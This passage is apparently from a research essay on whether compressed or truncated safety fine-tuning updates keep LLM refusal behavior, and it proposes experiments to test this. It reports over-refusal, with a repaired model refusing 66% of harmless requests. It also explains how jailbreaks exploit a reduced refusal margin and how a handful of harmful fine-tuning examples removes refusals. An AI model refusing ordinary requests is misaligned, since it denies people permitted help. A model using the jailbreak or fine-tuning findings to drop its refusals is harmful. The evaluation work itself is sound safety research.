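A damaged model can also look safe because it writes nonsense. Compressed models that process images and text often produce incoherent answers that resemble refusals, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The paper therefore counts genuine refusals, incoherent failures and coherent harmful answers separately. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) describes a similar problem with multi-step harmful tasks, where smaller models often complete almost none because they lack the skill.

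Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if its text was reasonably predictable under the original model. This excludes most nonsense, but a refusal phrase repeated endlessly still passes because repetition is very predictable. Such text made up 1,273 of the 28,417 refusals that passed, mostly in one control experiment.

Needless refusals can also inflate a safety score. Lee and colleagues tried to repair a Qwen model by adding the original model's refusal direction back into its activations. The repaired model refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones, compared with 99% and 0% for the original.

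### Present refusal and its margin

Two models can refuse the same requests today and differ in how much it takes to make them comply. Suppose a model can begin its answer with either a refusal or an agreement. Its margin is

$$m = \log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{P(\text{agreement})}, \qquad P(\text{agreement}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

A model with $m = 6$ agrees 0.25% of the time, while one with $m = 1$ agrees 27% of the time. If the engineer always takes the most probable opening (greedy decoding), both models refuse every time. A jailbreak that lowers the margin by 2 would then make only the $m = 1$ model agree.

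Perin and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their truncated models could have lost much of their margin without any change in the attack success rate (ASR). Truncation to six directions might leave $m$ at 6 or reduce it to 1, and the test would give the same result.

Real refusals depend on more than one choice, but the opening often matters a lot. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts while forbidding apologies, 101 answers changed from safe to harmful. In 92 of them, the first token had already changed.

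Further training can expose differences in margin too. Perin and colleagues' Llama models looked equally safe until they were trained on mathematics. Lee and colleagues' results suggest another measure, the number of harmful examples needed to remove most refusals. Five were enough for Llama-3.1-8B. For Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, ten were too few but 25 were enough.

Perin and colleagues also mapped how ASR changed as they moved a model's weights along two directions, one that strengthened the safety update and one that followed later fine-tuning. The original safe model lay in a narrow region of low ASR, close to an unsafe region. Strengthening the leading directions moved it to a wider safe region. They did not map the direction in which truncation moves the weights, so a truncated model could be safe on AdvBench but closer than the original to the unsafe region.

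### Why a probe cannot replace a behavioral test

Examining activations with a probe may not avoid these problems. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* used a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. At the last token of a request, this probe still worked in fine-tuned versions that complied with most harmful requests, so a safety test based on it would have given those versions a perfect score. The probe shows that information about harm is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

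A probe at the last token before the answer was more informative. The researchers measured the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of those scores. In versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten points, the gap shrank to a median of 38% of its size in the original model, compared with 87% in the other versions.

This measurement still can't be converted into a rate of compliance with harmful requests. In versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusals had clearly weakened, the gap was 57% to 76% of its original size. It was smaller, at 42% to 50%, in some Gemma versions whose compliance had risen by no more than eight points. The probe could help an engineer choose which compressed versions of one model to test first, but the researchers did not test truncated updates.

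### An experiment that could separate the three views

An adequate experiment would start with a full fine-tune and the exact model it came from. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning stage would be a good choice because it produced nearly all of that model's safety improvement. Researchers would truncate the update to ranks ranging from zero to full and compare each version with controls of equal energy.

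One control would keep a random set $R$ of $k$ singular directions and multiply them by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i\in R}\sigma_i^2}}$$

so that they have the same energy as the top $k$. In the earlier example with one singular value of 10 and 900 of 1, this would multiply a single random tail direction by 10. Keeping 100 tail directions at their natural strength would also match the energy. Both versions are worth testing, because the first changes the strength of the directions and the second changes their number.

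A bottom-$k$ control would do the same with the $k$ smallest directions. The researchers should also remove the top $k$ directions and keep the rest. In Perin and colleagues' largest Llama update, removing the top six would leave at least 85% of the energy, so a complete loss of refusal would be strong evidence that those six are necessary. They should also scale the whole update down to the size of the truncated one, to check whether the choice of directions matters.

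Researchers would need to test every version on the same requests, so that they can count how many answers change in each direction. The requests should cover plain refusals, jailbreaks, long conversations, needless refusals, lying under pressure, sycophancy and ordinary skills. In the Qwen1.5-MoE test with apologies forbidden, 101 answers became harmful and 14 became safe. Between two runs of the unchanged model, only 9 answers changed in one direction and 11 in the other, so the effect was much larger than the noise.

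Researchers also need to train with several seeds, because changing only the seed in the probe study changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. They should choose the rank on one set of requests and test it on another, so that the result doesn't depend on a rank that scored well by chance.

They would then fine-tune each version again on harmless data and on increasing numbers of harmful examples. This would need more compute than generating and judging answers, which took Potraghloo and colleagues only minutes on one GPU for 1,416 requests.

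The table lists each view's predictions. The third view's are less specific because directions can be enough to produce refusal even if other skills also use them.

| Measurement | Refusal sits in a few leading directions | The tail carries behavior that matters | No direction belongs to safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Return at a low rank | Return at a low rank | Return alongside other skills |
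| Jailbreak resistance and borderline judgment | Return at about the same rank as plain refusals | Return only at a higher rank | Return alongside other skills |
| Removing the top directions | Removes refusal | Removes plain refusals but leaves some finer judgment | Weakens refusal and other skills together |
| Refusal after more training | Close to the full model's, even at low rank | Weaker than the full model's until the rank is high | No clear prediction |

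Only the second view leads to a prediction about honesty. If the tail carries the subtler effects of training, honesty under pressure should return later than plain refusals.

If plain refusals came back at rank 3 but jailbreak resistance needed rank 300, Perin and colleagues' AdvBench result would be correct. Engineers still couldn't rely on it to decide how far to compress a safety update. If truncation did no better than shrinking the whole update to the same size, the order of the singular directions would have little to do with safety, and neither of the first two views would explain the results.
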